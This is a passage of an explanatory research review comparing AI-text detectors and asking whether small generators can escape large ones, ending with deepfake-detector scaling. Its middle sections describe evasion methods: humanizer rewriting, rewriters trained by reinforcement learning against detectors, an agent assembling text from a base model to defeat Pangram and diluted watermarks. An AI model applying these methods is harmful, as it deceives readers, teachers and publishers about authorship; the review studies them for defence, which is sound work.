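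The products score text on different scales, so Jabarian and Imas also compared them at equal false-positive rates. The table shows the share of AI passages each detector missed with its threshold set to wrongly flag about 1% of human passages.

| Detector | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
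| Originality.ai | 3.6% | 13.7% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| Open RoBERTa detector | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Pangram missed between one and six of the 1,992 passages from each model. At a stricter false positive limit of 0.5%, Pangram missed fewer than 0.4% of AI passages, Originality.ai missed up to 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them. GPTZero had apparently given about 14 human passages the same top score as the AI passages it caught at the looser limit, so no threshold could separate them.

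The choice of threshold matters even more for Originality.ai. When Jabarian and Imas picked the best threshold for each genre, the detector missed less than 5% of each model's passages in every genre. With a single threshold of 0.5, it missed 37% of the passages from Claude Opus 4. The first result overstates the detector's accuracy, because the researchers picked the thresholds using the same passages they tested it on. An operator can't do that with texts whose authors are unknown.

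The open detector is one of OpenAI's RoBERTa models, trained on text from GPT-2. Its failure here shows how badly an old detector can do on text from new generators, but not how a current open detector would compare with the commercial ones.

Very short texts were harder for GPTZero than for Pangram. Of the 67 Amazon reviews under 50 words from each generator model, Pangram missed at most one and GPTZero missed up to nine. Originality.ai returned no score for some short texts, so Jabarian and Imas left it out of this test.

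Companies update their products often, so such rankings soon go out of date. GPTZero reran the benchmark in 2026 and reported an accuracy of 99.5% for its own product, 99.1% for Pangram and 85% for Originality.ai. These results deserve some caution because GPTZero was testing its own product, but the first two figures are so close that their order hardly matters.

### When a chatbot imitates an author

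Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on newer generators and a harder task. Its human texts were 495 passages from before 2022, each about 500 words long. They came from 99 published authors, with five passages per author, and were divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers.

To produce the AI texts, Epoch AI showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. For each imitation, it had the same model write on the same topic from a plain prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This gave 297 imitations and 297 ordinary passages.

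| Detector | Human text wrongly flagged | Missed, plain prompt | Missed, imitation | Imitated blogs | Imitated fiction | Imitated science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0.7% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

Adding five writing samples to the prompt raised Pangram's misses from none to 30 of 297, although the generators and detectors were the same in both conditions. A generator can therefore become harder to detect without becoming larger.

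Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three products. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations. One possible reason is that human scientific prose is formal and predictable. Smirnov found that these qualities can make detectors mistake human text for AI text, and a company that tunes its detector to avoid this error may miss more AI text.

Which generator was hardest to catch depended on the detector. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations and 5% of GPT-5.5's, while Originality.ai missed 14% of Gemini's and 27% of GPT-5.5's. The difference between generators is probably not just a matter of how close each model's writing is to human writing, because then we would expect all the detectors to have the most trouble with the same model.

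Some of the misses were "mixed" verdicts. Counting those as detections would cut Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%, and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. This would have added no false positives in this test, because neither product called any human passage mixed. But *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked both products on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT's release, and found much higher false-positive rates for Pangram when "mixed" counted as AI use. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its less confident verdicts.

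### A contest between generators and detectors

In the NIST pilot study by Iyer and colleagues, unlike in the audits, the generators' makers were trying to beat the detectors. Six teams built generators and eleven built detectors. The generators had to summarize about 25 news articles in at most 250 words, and the detectors had to tell these summaries from ones written by people, without seeing the articles.

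| Round | Detector teams | Detector entries | AI summaries | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 50 | 64 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 137 | 430 | 100 |
| 3 | 6 | 160 | 1,503 | 180 |

In the first round, NIST generated all the AI summaries with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet the detectors' AUCs still ranged from about 0.4, worse than guessing, to 1. From the second round on, the detectors were also tested on text from the other teams' generators. Text from a few generators got past most of the detectors, but a few detectors caught text from almost every generator. In the third round, the best-documented strong detector reached an AUC of about 0.997 against 26 of the roughly 50 generator entries, including GPT-4.

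Another detector's results show how unreliable a single good score can be. Its AUC was 0.997 against seven entries from one generator team but 0.497 against two other entries from the same team. It rated the summaries in those two entries as almost certainly human.

AUCs were generally higher in later rounds, which Iyer and colleagues take as a sign that the detectors improved. The evidence is weak because the test summaries changed each time, and five of the eleven detector teams had dropped out by the third round. If the weaker teams left, the average would have risen even if no detector had improved.

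The contest also can't show whether a detector is reliable at a strict threshold. With 180 human summaries, a 1% false-positive rate means about two are wrongly flagged, which is too few to measure the rate accurately.

NIST is running a larger text challenge in 2026. According to NIST's *GenAI* page, separate teams will write the prompts, and detectors will also have to predict what share of the public would believe each text. The schedule listed a trial run in September and October but no dates for the main phases. By late October, NIST had published results only from the pilot.

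### What the companies disclose

Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *GPTZero*, describe their company's detector as a neural network trained on labelled examples, but keep its architecture and settings secret. They chose this type of network because it does better on familiar kinds of text. Epoch AI instead describes GPTZero as relying on how surprising a text's words are, which would make it a likelihood scorer.

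GPTZero's training collection has about 28.6 million documents, including 16 million from news and 8 million from web articles. This is close to the 28 million human documents in Pangram's 2024 pool, although GPTZero's total includes AI text. To find hard examples, GPTZero lets users dispute verdicts and groups the disputed documents to see which kinds of writing it handles badly. It then collects more text of those kinds for the next version. It also trains on AI text altered to escape detection.

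Pangram's hard examples come from its detector's own false positives rather than from users' complaints. Emi and Spero attribute most of their advantage over rivals to their data and training method rather than to the network itself. They suspect that adding random examples soon stops helping because nearly all of them are already easy for the network.

*Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes that version as a "transformer-style architecture adapted for sequence classification", which could be almost any size. Pangram's *Model card* (2026) for version 3.3 says that all the company's version 3 detectors use the technology from *EditLens*. The *EditLens* experiments used models with 3 billion to 24 billion parameters, so the product may be in the same range. The improvements listed for version 3.3 include better detection of recent Claude and GPT models and fewer false positives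 on non-native English.

#### Pangram 4's error rates

*Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai et al., 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, about one human document in 24,000, a miss rate of 0.34%, and an AUC of 0.9916. These figures can't all describe the same scores on the same texts. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI texts at that false-positive rate catches at least as many at every higher rate, so its AUC must be at least 0.9966. The reported AUC probably comes from a different test or a different score.

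Independent tests have not covered enough documents to confirm Pangram's reported false-positive rate of 0.0041%. Pangram 3.3 made no errors on Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.6% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Pangram 4.1 had no false positives on 9,687 documents in the study by Desai and colleagues, which rules out rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That is an excellent result, but the limit is still about seven times Pangram's figure.

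#### Each company's tests favour its own product

Adam and colleagues compared GPTZero with Pangram 3.1 and Originality.ai on five kinds of writing, with 1,000 human and 1,000 AI texts of each kind. The generators were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast. GPTZero missed at most 2.6% of the AI texts in each kind. Pangram missed 0.2% of the essays but 12.8% of the scientific abstracts and 11.2% of the product reviews.

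The reported accuracies imply that both products wrongly flagged no more than about 0.4% of human texts of any kind. Pangram's misses on product reviews are hard to reconcile with Jabarian and Imas's audit, where it missed at most 0.5% of Amazon reviews generated by any model. The two tests used different generators, prompts and thresholds, and the company designed its own test, so neither result shows which product is better.

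### What the tests can show about size

The audits compare products that differ in training data, methods and probably size. Pangram's lead over Originality.ai in the first audit could come from any of these. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would need to train the same detector at several sizes on the same data, as Zellers and colleagues did with Grover.

You can't infer a detector's size from its price either. In Jabarian and Imas's audit, Pangram was the most accurate and the cheapest, at an average of 2.3 cents per passage, versus 4.1 cents for Originality.ai and 5.7 cents for GPTZero. Pangram 4 costs 5 cents per 100 words, two to ten times as much as its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents* (2026). A larger model could explain the increase, but so could growing demand, since Pangram's monthly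 users rose from 2,700 to 120,000 in a year.

A detector's name can be misleading about its size. Iyer and colleagues describe RADAR-Vicuna-7B, one of NIST's baseline detectors, as a fine-tuned version of Vicuna, a language model with 7 billion parameters. But Adam and colleagues say the released detector is a RoBERTa model. If so, it has a few hundred million parameters at most, not the 7 billion its name suggests.

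Some detectors in other tests have known sizes. *SnapJudge* (2026) built detectors with 27 billion parameters for mathematical writing. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they caught between about 88% and 96% of AI passages, depending on the test and the file format, while the best of several simple classifiers caught only 31% of proofs by leading models. The large network clearly helped, but this comparison can't show whether a network of intermediate size would have been enough. The second-place system in the 2026 PAN-CLEF contest included *Vanguard*, a detector built on ModernBERT-large, which has only about 400 million parameters.

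#### Larger and smaller generators

The audits provide a little evidence about the effect of generator size. All three products missed more text from Claude Opus 4 than from Sonnet 4, which is cheaper and probably smaller. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google built for speed and low cost, was the hardest generator for Pangram to detect and the easiest for Originality.ai.

In the NIST pilot, the detectors' AUCs against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not differ significantly. The twelve best entries against GPT-3.5 all did better against GPT-4, the more capable model. But nine of those entries came from one team, and GPT-3.5 could handle only six of the ten topics because of its limited input length.

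No audit tested a modern commercial detector against a small generator, which is the case that matters most here. But Adam and colleagues list poor performance on "lower quality LLMs like GPT-2, OPT" among the possible blind spots of a detector like theirs. GPT-2 has far fewer parameters than current chatbots, so a small generator may be hard to detect simply because the detector was trained on little text like its output.

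### Experienced readers as detectors

People can recognize AI text without a computing advantage. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired readers to judge English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half the articles came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a chatbot wrote the other half to match their titles and lengths.

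Four readers who seldom or never used chatbots for writing did little better than guessing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, and were confident in their answers. Five readers who often used chatbots for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones, though the researchers gave them no training or feedback.

The five experts judged 300 articles in total, including some that a model had reworded to escape detection. Their majority vote was wrong only once, when it missed an article by OpenAI's o1-pro. Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero caught every unaltered GPT-4o article but only 77% of those by o1-pro. The company behind GPTZero points out that the researchers used the January 2025 version, so newer versions may do better.

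Voting explains much of the experts' success. If five readers each catch 93% of AI articles and make their mistakes independently, at least three will catch an article 99.7% of the time. Real readers' mistakes aren't fully independent, but these readers relied on different clues, and the majority vote stayed accurate when one of them failed. That reader caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three tests, but only 17% of o1-pro's articles, and none of the o1-pro articles written to sound more human. The reader had relied too heavily on informal language as a sign of a human author.

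The experts looked for words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structures, and vaguely optimistic endings. Inexperienced readers often treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. In the test with Claude's text, one expert who had never used Claude wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles as AI-written. But three other experts without experience of Claude still caught nearly all of its articles.

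Russell and colleagues also turned the experts' explanations into a written guide and gave it to GPT-4o. Its detection rate across all the tests rose from 71% to 76%, but its false-positive rate also rose from 7% to 9%. The guide therefore gave the model only a small part of the experts' skill. Newer models detect AI text better, and the leading prompted judges in Desai and colleagues' study rival Pangram.

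A vote by five expert readers cost $10 per article, at $2 per reader, while Pangram charged about 2 cents for a news article in Jabarian and Imas's audit. Expert readers are practical for a disputed prize or a serious accusation against a student, but far too expensive for routine screening.

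## Can a small generator escape a large text detector?

A small generator can escape a large text detector. GPTZero and Pangram caught nearly all ordinary chatbot text in the audits, but both rate text from some models with only 8 billion parameters as almost certainly human. The generator's training matters more than its size here. Base models, which haven't been trained to write like an assistant, escape most easily. The sizes of these two detectors are secret, but in a few tests, open detectors of known size also missed some text from smaller generators.

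### Text that escapes without trying

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong et al., 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model continued the first sentence of each of 256 human-written passages, and the detectors scored only the continuations. The table shows the average probability that each detector gave to "human".

| Generator | GPTZero | Pangram |
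|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The two generators are the same size, and nobody had tried to disguise their text. The researchers found similar gaps with Qwen3 8B and when AI wrote the opening sentences.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly respond to traces of instruction tuning, rather than anything common to all machine-written text. To test this, they trained the instruction-tuned models further on ordinary web pages. The models' text regained much of its human appearance, although the extra training did not involve detectors.

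Studies of style fit this explanation. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models tend to write in a dense, noun-heavy style, while Llama base models use several grammatical features at rates closer to those of people. Instruction-tuned models often add clauses like "leaning on his agility". According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, language models use such clauses two to five times as often as people do. Aerts (2026) gives Pangram's own, similar account in *How does Pangram work?*, writing that assistant models have to produce clear, helpful prose and that the preferences they pick up in training are very hard to suppress afterwards.

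However, a base model is awkward to use because it continues a text instead of following instructions. Dhingra and Pruthi (2026), in *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, showed OLMo-2, an open base model with 32 billion parameters, two examples and then asked it to complete writing tasks. An AI judge rated only 7% of its stories as coherent, and its answers to health questions earned 13% of the available marks. Pangram 4 gave the health answers an average AI score of 85%, so text from a base model doesn't always look human to a detector.

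### Can a detector learn to catch base models?

Dhingra and Pruthi report that Pangram treats base-model text as outside its detector's scope, and they urge detector companies to train on such text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the model card for Pangram 4.1 also excludes AI translations.

The generators of 2019 were all base models, so the RoBERTa and Grover detectors from that year were trained on base-model text, and they did well on it. Such training can also carry over to new base models. Pu and colleagues trained a detector on text from several base models, and it lost little accuracy on the LLaMA models they had left out.

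These results suggest that the commercial detectors' failures come partly from their training data. They don't show that a detector could catch today's base models at a 1% false-positive rate, because the early studies mostly measured accuracy and newer base models imitate human writing better than GPT-2 did. Training moves a base model's text closer to the human distribution, which lowers the TV and therefore the best performance any detector can achieve. Dhingra and Pruthi consider it an open question whether base-model text will stay distinguishable as the models grow.

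### Rewriting machine text

A more common way to hide a chatbot's text is to have another model rewrite it, but this can make the text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine*, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters rewrote ChatGPT answers, 200 from each of two collections, and five trained classifiers judged the results. Light rewriting raised the AUC in nine of the ten comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the rewriter, itself an instruction-tuned model, adding its own patterns to ChatGPT's. Heavier rewriting lowered the AUC in eight of the ten, by varying amounts. On one collection, RoBERTa's AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.962 and DistilBERT's from 0.990 to 0.857. All five classifiers had fewer than 200 million parameters, so detectors much smaller than the rewriter still caught most of its text.

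Xu and colleagues instead trained models to turn AI passages back into the human passages they came from, then applied the rewriter repeatedly. With each round, GPTZero and Pangram rated the text as more human, but its meaning drifted. In one news story, ten rounds changed the date of criticism of the London police from 2016 to November 2018. Both detectors rated the new version 100% human, and the AI judge that scored how well the meaning was preserved still gave it 9 out of 10. Such scores can therefore miss errors that matter to a reader.

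The method didn't work on every model. When Xu and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 nano through OpenAI's service, its rewrites kept the original meaning, but the detectors still caught them. The researchers suspect that the service adds its own assistant-style training, though they couldn't check this.

Dhingra and Pruthi later tried the same rewriting method on responses by Claude Opus 5. After ten rounds, Pangram 4's average AI score fell from 77% to 44%, but the average quality score fell from 87% to 37%. On tasks that required answers based on a supplied document, the factual accuracy score dropped from 82% to 0.5%, so the method is of little use to anyone who needs accurate text.

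#### Commercial rewriting tools

Many companies sell rewriting tools, often called humanizers. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram held up well against one of them, StealthGPT, while results for the other detectors varied. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 such tools in October 2026, using scores from seven commercial detectors. The average probability that a text was human, according to these scores, ranged from 13% for the least evasive tool to 96% for the most evasive, with StealthGPT at 60%.

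All 11 tools also damaged the text, changing or dropping at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any, depending on the tool. Many of these changes were to phrases in quotation marks that weren't anyone's actual words, but 10 of the 11 tools still changed or dropped a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents.

Tools that were better at evading detection were not consistently less accurate, so a better tool might evade detection without damaging the text. An open rewriter with 12 billion parameters kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in government texts, but it reworded most of the quotations.

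Wang and colleagues also ran detectors on this rewriter's output, with thresholds set to flag 5% of the human originals. Binoculars caught 8% of the rewrites, but it had caught only 5% of the AI drafts before the rewriting, so the rewriting doesn't explain why it missed so many. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, caught 73% of the drafts and 57% of the rewrites.

#### When the original author was a person

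The AI drafts in that test were rewrites of human texts, and such rewrites seem especially hard to detect. In *ARB*, Perrone and Romano (2026) tested this directly with four generators of 3 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Detector | AI text | AI text, rewritten by the same model | Human text, rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
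| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |

Binoculars used two Falcon models with 7 billion parameters each, so together they were larger than any of the generators. The detector caught most of the text the generators wrote from scratch and missed most of the text they only reworded. Some of these misses may be reasonable, though a publisher that bans AI editing would count them as failures.

#### Rewriters that practise against a detector

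An attacker can also train a rewriter by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever a detector labels its output human. The rewriter then learns that detector's weaknesses, which other detectors may not share. In tests by Xu and colleagues, StealthRL, a rewriter trained this way against open detectors, had little success against GPTZero or Pangram.

Access to a detector helps an attacker evade it. Perrone and Romano describe GradEscape, a 2025 attack that trains a small rewriting model using either the detector's inner workings or a copy built from its outputs. The attack evaded deployed commercial detectors. A company with a detector of any size can make such copying harder by limiting how many texts a customer can check.

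### A large agent and a small base model

Dhingra and Pruthi found a way to avoid the loss of meaning. Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, planned each response and assembled most of it from passages that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 had written. The agent selected the usable passages and added short pieces of text to connect them. The researchers tested this on 100 examples of each of four tasks. The quality scores measure a different property for each task, such as coherence for stories.

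| Task | Quality, agent alone | Quality, with base model | Pangram 4 AI score, agent alone | Pangram 4 AI score, with base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 100% | 89% | 100% | 6% |
| Answers based on a document | 82% | 88% | 13% | 3% |
| Following precise instructions | 96% | 94% | 97% | 23% |
| Health questions | 70% | 62% | 100% | 66% |
| Average | 87% | 83% | 77% | 24% |

The fall from 77% to 24% is in the average score for how much of the text looks AI-written, though the researchers call it a drop in the detection rate. Pangram labelled 83% of the agent's own responses AI or mixed, compared with 36% of the assembled ones. The average also understates the effect on original writing because it includes the document task, where the agent's score was already low: it copied heavily from the supplied document even without the base model. On the other three tasks, the average score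 fell from 99% to 32%.

The agent failed to escape detection when it wrote all the text itself. Pangram's average score was still 82% when the agent was asked for more human-sounding prose. It was 75% when the agent could check its drafts with Pangram, though that test was smaller, with 30 examples per task. Claude Opus 5 is a far more capable writer than OLMo-2, but it got past the detector only by using OLMo-2's words.

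The method cost 8 to 30 times as much as using the agent alone, for example about $1.70 per story instead of 6 cents, plus the cost of running the base model. That would make it too expensive for most bulk spam, but not for a student with one essay to hand in. The attacker also needs access to a leading model, so the small generator doesn't escape detection on its own.

### Does a larger generator escape more often?

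A small generator seems able to escape a large text detector if it is a base model. Dhingra and Pruthi collected 30 short passages from each of six base models and ran them through Pangram 4. They also had an agent assemble 30 stories from each of four of those models.

| Base model | Passages labelled AI or mixed, out of 30 | AI score of assembled stories | Coherence of assembled stories |
|---|---|---|---|
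| OLMo-2 7B | 8 | 22% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 14 | 44% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 33% | 83% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 1 | 4% | 93% |

The two OLMo-2 models are the cleanest comparison because they belong to the same family. The larger one escaped more often and wrote better stories. Factors other than size also matter, since Gemma 3 27B did worse in assembled stories than OLMo-2 7B, which is about a quarter of its size. Dhingra and Pruthi suspect that the developers of Gemma and Qwen trained their base models on more assistant-style text, which would leave some of the traces that detectors look for.

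Smaller base models are easier to catch, which helps defenders somewhat. But Pangram still missed more than half of the passages from every model in the table, including those with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Making a rewriter larger helps only up to a point. Xu and colleagues trained rewriters with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Among the Qwen3 models, results improved up to 4 billion parameters and hardly changed beyond that. The 70-billion-parameter Llama preserved meaning slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter version, but the two performed about equally well overall. The 8-billion-parameter rewriter also clearly beat DIPPER, an older rewriter with 11 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues think a rewriter only has to be large enough to paraphrase competently. A 4-billion-parameter model can run on an ordinary laptop, so limited computing power would hardly hinder an attacker.

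### Training detectors on disguised text

Defenders can collect the output of an evasion method and train on it. RADAR, a 2023 detector, does this throughout its training, using a rewriter that is itself trained to evade the detector. DAMAGE, a 2025 project by Pangram's researchers, examined 19 commercial rewriting tools, then trained a detector to catch their output.

RADAR's later results show that the protection from such training can weaken. In Perrone and Romano's test, RADAR caught 66.8% of direct AI text and 12.2% of AI-rewritten human text. In the test by Wang and colleagues, it caught 5% of the rewrites and flagged 5% of the human originals, which is no better than flagging texts at random. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, also report that earlier detectors trained in this way, including RADAR, fell close to chance under strong rewriting when trained on few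 labelled examples. Their own method trains the detector against a rewriter that is given examples of the most human-looking and most machine-looking texts collected so far. Four kinds of attack succeeded against it 10% of the time on average, 3.7 percentage points less often than against the best earlier methods.

Pangram has also improved. Version 3.3.2 labelled 11% of the assembled responses in the agent study as AI or mixed, and Pangram 4 labelled 36%. It is unknown whether a larger model contributed to the gain.

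#### A contest in evasion

ELOQUENT, an annual contest held alongside the PAN detection contest, invites teams to produce machine text that passes for human. To test whether a successful method keeps working, Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*, used the 2025 winning method to disguise text from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and an open Qwen model. The disguised text from the three closed models evaded a standard RoBERTa detector 96% to 99% of the time. They then trained a larger RoBERTa on examples of disguised text, and the same method evaded it at most 2.5% of the time.

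The new detector was tiny compared with leading chatbots, so a defender who has examples of an evasion method may not need a large model to stop it. However, the differences that Galat and Rizoiu report imply that this detector missed at least half of the undisguised text from the same generators. It seems to have learned to recognize signs of the evasion method better than signs of machine writing in general.

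Unusual literary styles also got past the retrained detector, and the best of these methods evaded it 80% of the time. That rate rose slightly, to 85%, after Galat and Rizoiu added about 1,000 passages of similar human prose to the training data, which they had expected to fix the problem. The generator did better by writing unlike the detector's training data than by imitating the human texts in it, which failed almost completely.

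Different detectors missed different text. A separate group of detectors, trained on the contest's standard data, missed only 19% of the text that had fooled the retrained one. Other styles fooled this group up to 93% of the time but failed against the retrained detector. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a publisher uses therefore can't be sure which style to choose. A publisher might do better with two differently trained detectors than with one larger one, but using both could add their false positives together, and the publisher would have to keep the total within the same strict limit.

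Commercial detectors have similar gaps. In Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist found that Pangram handled certain unusual forms of writing badly. The journalist then built a set of 588 AI texts around that weakness, and Pangram classified 86% of them as human. The texts were chosen to fool it, so this result doesn't measure its usual miss rate. Imitating a particular author was less effective in Epoch AI's test, where about 10% of the texts escaped detection.

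The 2025 PAN contest is a rare comparison of detectors of very different sizes. According to Galat and Rizoiu, the winner was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on disguised text, which scored 0.989. A simple classifier that used short word sequences scored 0.922 and beat most of the neural detectors, including many that were far larger.

### Watermarks depend on a key

A company that runs a generator can make its text easier to detect by adding a watermark. Dhingra and Pruthi describe a common scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens determine a "green" part of the vocabulary, and the generator becomes slightly more likely to pick a green token. Anyone with the key can work out which tokens were green and count them. If a share *γ* of the vocabulary is green at each step, and *G* of a text's *N* tokens are green, the test computes

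*z* = (*G* − *γN*) / √(*γ*(1 − *γ*)*N*)

Suppose *γ* is 0.25 and the text has 200 tokens. Without a watermark, about 50 tokens will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the watermark raises the count to 100, *z* is 8.2. An operator who accepts one false positive in 100,000 needs a *z* of only about 4.3, so the test catches this text easily.

A program small enough to run on a phone can detect the watermark of even the largest generator if it has the key. No detector has this advantage without the key, whatever its size.

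Mixing in unwatermarked text weakens the signal. If only 20 of the 200 tokens come from the watermarked generator and half of those are green, the expected count is 10 + 45 = 55, and *z* falls to 0.8. The same dilution occurs when an agent takes most of its words from a base model. Dhingra and Pruthi estimated the effect for Claude, whose text Anthropic began to watermark in 2026. They had no access to Anthropic's detector, so they simulated a watermark of the kind described above. At one false positive in 100,000, they estimate that the test would detect less than 2% of the assembled responses on three of the four tasks, and 40% on the health questions, where the agent had written more of the text itself.

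Watermarking also can help only if the generator's operator adds the watermark. Someone who runs an open model at home can leave it out, so watermarking protects least against the small private generators that a defender would hope to catch with a larger detector.

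## Do bigger models and datasets catch more fake images and video?

Bigger models and datasets often catch more fakes, but the gains level off and depend on what the extra data contains. In the largest study of fake faces, errors fell steadily as the training data became more varied, but a detector with 631 million parameters did no better than one with 303 million. In other experiments, detectors kept improving as they grew to 7 billion parameters, mostly on images collected online. None of these studies also varied the generator's size, as the Grover experiment did for text.

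### What image detectors look for

Most of the generators in these studies are GANs, which train against a detector, or diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step to form an image. Both can leave traces in the pixels. For example, a GAN enlarges a small grid of numbers into a full image, which can create regular patterns that are easier to spot after a program separates the image's coarse and fine detail.

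Many deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos, usually of people) have a different weakness. In a face swap, a program generates a new face and pastes it into a real photograph or video frame. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis*, write this last step as

*I* = *M* × *F* + (1 − *M*) × *B*

*F* is the generated face and *B* is the original frame. The mask *M* is 1 inside the pasted region and 0 outside it. At the edge, *M* can fall between 0 and 1, and a pixel where it is 0.5 is an equal mix of *F* and *B*. Mixing the images this way, called alpha blending, can leave a faint seam where the brightness or texture changes. The seam comes from the pasting, so it can appear no matter which generator made the face.

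Recent detectors often start from a large vision model already trained on general images. CLIP and Perception Encoder learned by matching pictures with captions, while the DINO models learned from pictures alone. Researchers usually leave most or all of this model unchanged and train a small classifier on its output. The vision model therefore contains nearly all of the detector's parameters, so making the detector bigger means choosing a bigger vision model.

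### How errors fall as the training data grows

In *Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) built ScaleDF, a collection for measuring the effect of scale. It has 5.8 million real face images from 51 existing datasets, which they call domains, and 8.8 million fakes from 102 generation methods. They trained detectors on up to 46 domains and 88 methods, then tested them on the remaining domains and methods and on six older benchmarks. They used three frames from each video.

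The average error, measured as 1 minus the AUC, followed a power law:

1 − AUC = *A* × *N*^−*α*

*A* is 0.729 and *α* is 0.476 when *N* is the number of real domains, and they are 0.618 and 0.375 when *N* is the number of fake-generation methods. Doubling the number of domains therefore cuts the error by about 28%, and doubling the number of methods cuts it by about 23%. The error showed no sign of levelling off in either case. The formulas suggest that an average AUC of 0.95 would take about 280 domains or 820 methods (Wang and colleagues give 300 and 700).

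Adding images from the same sources helped much less. With all 46 domains and 88 methods, the fitted curve is

1 − AUC = 0.112 + 21,000 × (*N* + 134,000)^−0.915

where *N* is now the number of training images. The second term shrinks towards zero, so even unlimited images from these sources would leave the AUC at about 0.888. The full collection already reached 0.886. When Wang and colleagues threw away nine-tenths of the real images but kept every domain, the AUC fell only to 0.879.

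Wang and colleagues also trained vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small squares, in five sizes from 22 million to 631 million parameters. Performance improved up to 303 million parameters but no further. They think this is the largest size that ScaleDF can support, and they expect larger models to help if the data becomes more varied. The experiment doesn't rule that out, but enlarging a detector without adding new kinds of training data may not improve it.

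Randomly compressing and distorting the training images raised the average AUC from 0.818 to 0.886, a larger change than most of the extra images produced. Choosing a different starting model of the same size (CLIP, SigLIP 2 or an ordinary image classifier) changed the average by less than 0.01.

Removing FaceForensics++, a popular 2019 dataset that contributed one domain and four methods to ScaleDF, lowered the AUC on the older benchmark Celeb-DF V2 from 0.915 to 0.868 but hardly changed it on newer benchmarks. The dozens of other methods in ScaleDF evidently couldn't fully replace a few that resembled the fakes in the older test.

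### When more data made a detector worse

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (GuangJian Team, Ant Group, 2026) describes DeFakerOne, a detector that uses a vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters to classify images as real or fake, and a second model to mark the altered regions. The team added about 14 million samples from ScaleDF to its 2.336 million training samples of face forgery. The detector's AUC on public deepfake benchmarks then fell by 4.9% relative to its earlier value, equivalent to a drop from 0.95 to about 0.90.

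This result is compatible with the power laws because Wang and colleagues varied the number of sources, whereas the GuangJian Team added one huge collection, ScaleDF, to a mixture that already worked. ScaleDF then made up about 86% of the face data. If the original samples were more like the benchmarks, the new ones may have reduced their influence on training. That would fit the FaceForensics++ result, where similarity between the training and test images also mattered. The team suggests that the cause could be redundant samples, a shift in the kinds of images, or a poor balance of data.

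DeFakerOne also has to detect altered documents, locally edited photographs and wholly generated images. When the team added more edited photographs to the training data, performance on them rose by about 16.5%, but it fell on documents and faces. After the team restored the balance by adding documents and generated images, average performance across the four kinds of image was about 9.6% higher than at the start, so more data helped when it supplied kinds of image that the training data had too few of.

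Models of the same size can differ in how well they detect fakes, and a model that describes pictures better can be worse at checking whether they are genuine. In a comparison of three vision-language models with about 2 billion parameters each, replacing the original model with either of two newer ones lowered performance on documents by 10% to 13%. The researchers think the newer models compress images more heavily and so lose small traces, such as changes along the edges of letters.

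### Learning to spot a seam

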